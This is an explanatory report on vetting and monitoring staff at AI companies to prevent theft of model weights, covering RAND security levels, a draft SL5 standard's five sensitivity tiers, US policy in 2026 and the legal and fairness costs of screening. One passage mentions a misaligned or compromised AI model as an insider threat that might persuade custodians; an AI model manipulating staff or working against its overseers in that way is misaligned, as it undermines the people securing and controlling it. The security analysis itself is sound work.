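Limiting how much data staff can take out reduces the harm one person can do. RAND suggests that a researcher might be allowed to take out 1 gigabyte a month. At that rate, one person would need 83 years to copy a 1,000-gigabyte model. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief could manage with a tenth of the data or less, because compressed or partial copies may still work well. Copying a tenth would take one person more than eight years, but it would take 50 people working together only two months.

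### Five tiers in the SL5 standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn RAND's highest security level into a draft standard. Their non-profit task force wants AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with several years, up to $1 billion and the equivalent of 1,000 experts.

The standard assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the US government's clearance questionnaire. The company checks the answers against sources a private employer can lawfully use.

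| Level | Checks and monitoring | Obligations on the employee |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal-record checks, account audits | Confidentiality agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form, closer monitoring | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds verified interviews with the employee and referees | Dual authorisation, notice of travel |
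| SenL-5 | The same interviews, intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

Companies would screen staff again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. The difference is small. An employee whose circumstances changed at a random moment would next be screened nine months later on average at the lowest level and six and a half months later at the highest. RAND's six-monthly screening would cut the average to three months. The standard also requires a new screening when someone moves to a more sensitive job or when monitoring raises a concern.

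The standard also requires controls beyond vetting. Only SenL-5 staff could enter the most secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people would have to be there at all times. Two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, would have to approve important operations on the weights.

The first main open question for Thiergart and colleagues is whether private vetting at this level can ever be good enough, or whether companies will need the government's help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. A private employer can check debts and criminal records and interview referees, but it cannot search intelligence files. Government help would make it easier to find candidates who already have links to a foreign service. It would reveal much less about honest candidates whom nobody has approached yet, because intelligence files are unlikely to show how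 they would respond.

The standard also describes a misaligned or compromised AI model as a distinct kind of insider threat, but leaves specific measures against it to later versions. So none of the five levels involves checking how staff respond to a persuasive model, although the custodians may work with the most capable models.

### What companies have committed to

AI companies have been less specific in public than the people advising them. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo reviewed two companies' published plans in 2025. Google DeepMind planned to raise security only to RAND's level 2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. That level includes security training and mock phishing but not background checks, and it does not account for staff who might be disloyal. Nevo found that OpenAI had not committed to concrete security measures, even for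 models that significantly increased the likelihood of biological or chemical terrorism.

A company may do more than it has promised, and it has some reason to keep the details of its vetting secret. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says the best current practice at leading AI companies falls short of level 5. It adds that, without a change of course, AI will likely automate much of AI research before companies reach that level. OpenAI's chief of information security and Anthropic's deputy chief both contributed to the draft standard, which suggests some interest within the companies, though Thiergart and colleagues caution that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

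### US policy in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) allows federal agencies to help AI companies vet their staff. On 5 June President Trump directed the defence and energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days (by 3 October) to protect the most advanced AI technology. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", among other forms of help. The memorandum does not require any company to vet anyone or specify which checks the agencies should offer.

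A week later the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. According to Just Security, Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide, including for its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, but it could impose similar ones on another model.

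Just Security argues that good vetting would let foreign staff keep working on such models. For the most sensitive jobs, it proposes that companies adapt the government's clearance guidelines, use a detailed questionnaire and continue checking people after hiring them. Nevo wants a larger role for the government, with federal agencies designing the screening. That might require exceptions to employment law, and Nevo cites the rules for nuclear power plants as a precedent.

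### What the clearance guidelines would look for

If an AI company used ODNI's clearance guidelines to assess an engineer with parents in China, large debts and a secret affair, three of the guidelines would matter most.

The guideline on foreign influence covers the engineer's parents. The adjudicator would consider how close the engineer is to them and whether the Chinese government could use them to put pressure on the engineer. The adjudicator could set the concern aside if the engineer's ties to the United States were so deep that the engineer would probably put its interests first. This judgment is the closest thing in the guidelines to a prediction of how someone would respond to pressure, but the adjudicator would base it on facts such as where the engineer's spouse and children live, not on anything the engineer had done under pressure.

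The financial guideline covers the debts, because someone who badly needs money may be easier to bribe. It would count in the engineer's favour if the debts came from an illness or a divorce and the engineer was repaying them. Unexplained wealth would also be a concern, since it might come from crime. These are sensible things to check, but looking for debts would flag many people who would refuse a bribe and miss some who would take one.

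Under personal conduct, the adjudicator would look for lies, broken rules and secrets that someone could exploit. If the engineer told their spouse about the affair, a blackmailer could no longer threaten to do so. This would improve the engineer's case, even though the engineer would be just as easy to frighten as before.

Under all three guidelines, companies would check for leverage an attacker could use against an engineer, but not how the engineer would respond to it. An attacker may not even need leverage. RAND points out that recruiters can pretend to work for anyone and adapt their stated aims to the employee's beliefs. A recruiter could tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that leaking a file would slow it down. Cuba recruited Ana Montes by appealing to her opposition to US policy in Central America, and she spied inside US intelligence for well over a decade.

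Recruiters can also create leverage that did not exist when the employer vetted the employee. In one method RAND describes, a recruiter persuades an employee to copy a file by presenting it as a minor request, then threatens to report the employee unless they do more.

Checks before hiring can also miss people who become a threat later. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) reports that most known insiders turned against their employers after joining, and that few joined with hostile intentions. Infiltrators may be better at avoiding discovery, so the known cases could understate their share. Even so, the finding is a good reason to put more effort into monitoring and supporting staff after hiring.

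RAND suggests one direct test of resistance. At level 3, a company's security team would preferably stage suspicious approaches to employees and check whether the employees report them. But people who resisted one mock phishing message often fell for another, so a company would need to stage several quite different approaches before drawing conclusions about any employee.

### Disclosure, nationality and talent

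California, where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters, gives job applicants rights that complicate secret checks. Under its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that uses an outside investigator's report on an applicant must explain the inquiry in writing, get the applicant's written permission and let them request a copy of the report. A spy who read the report could learn how they were detected, and Just Security quotes Lyons's objection that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

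The case for disclosure is also strong. Because spies are rare, a check for them will, like the polygraph, flag mostly innocent people, who can't correct a mistake they never see. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state's procedures for a narrow set of jobs. Either change would protect the investigation, but a wrongly rejected applicant might never learn why unless the government also created a right of appeal.

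Discrimination by nationality is a more serious objection, because it could affect a large part of the workforce. About 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to figures Just Security cites. Excluding foreigners would also be an inefficient way to keep out spies. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 300 of them foreign, and foreign governments recruit 5 in 1,000 of the foreign employees and 1 in 1,000 of the others. On average, excluding every foreigner would keep out 1.5 recruits and more than 298 innocent people, and leave 0.7 recruits among the American staff.

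Just Security favours judging people by their contacts and conduct. US arms export rules already provide a model. One provision lets companies ask whether an employee regularly travels to certain countries, has business there or stays in touch with their citizens. This is fairer than a ban, but an innocent employee who visits their parents every year could still fail. Some export rules also depend on nationality, however well a company vets its staff. US policy is to refuse licences to share military technical data with Chinese nationals, so a company might have to keep them out of some weapons-related tests.

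Strict vetting could also drive talented people away. Researchers who did their undergraduate degrees in China wrote a large share of the papers at leading AI conferences in 2024, and 72 percent of AI researchers educated there now work at American institutions. China is trying to recruit such people, and some would probably leave if American companies treated them all as suspects. China could then gain expertise without stealing anything. Government vetting could also be slow. The federal backlog exceeded 725,000 investigations in June 2018, according to Intelligence Community News' *Closing Insider Threat Gaps*. Graduated vetting would limit both problems, because only a few staff would face the longest checks.

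### Privacy and "dark" personality traits

A company that used the Private SF-86 would hold its employees' most sensitive personal information. According to RAND, hackers based in China broke into the US government's personnel office and compromised tens of millions of records from the original SF-86. A similar breach at an AI company could expose staff to the blackmail that the vetting was meant to prevent. Companies could reduce the risk by collecting less information and deleting answers after making a decision, but later investigators would then have less to compare with new answers.

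*Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain*, a 2023 post, warns that extreme monitoring harms privacy, trust and wellbeing. It recommends helping employees who have money troubles or poor mental health, and treating reports about colleagues mainly as a way to get them support. That could let a company deal with a problem before an attacker finds out about it. State laws may also prevent companies from monitoring staff as closely as the SL5 standard proposes. Thiergart and colleagues list how much monitoring states such as California and Illinois would allow as an unresolved question.

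The same post's summary recommends screening new staff for "dark" personality traits, such as deceitfulness, aggression and emotional coldness, but its main text calls this impractical because applicants can hide them. Such screening has some appeal because the worst mistakes the OSS assessors identified involved ruthless men whose calm they had mistaken for stability. But Martin and Mercer report that narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are associated with only a slightly higher risk of insider behaviour. If 1 in 1,000 employees would betray the company, and people with these traits were 1.5 times as likely to do so, the company would have to reject about 670 people with the traits to keep out one who would betray it.

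Martin, a former head of the British government's centre for protective security, and Mercer write that many established practices in personnel security "have only a limited basis in empirical evidence". They still favour vetting, combined with monitoring and a good security culture. Weak evidence does not prove that a check is useless, but it does affect how a company should use it. Checking a debt or a false statement on a CV is reasonable because the company can establish the facts and ask about them. Rejecting someone for a personality score is much harder to justify when nobody has shown that the score predicts who will give way.
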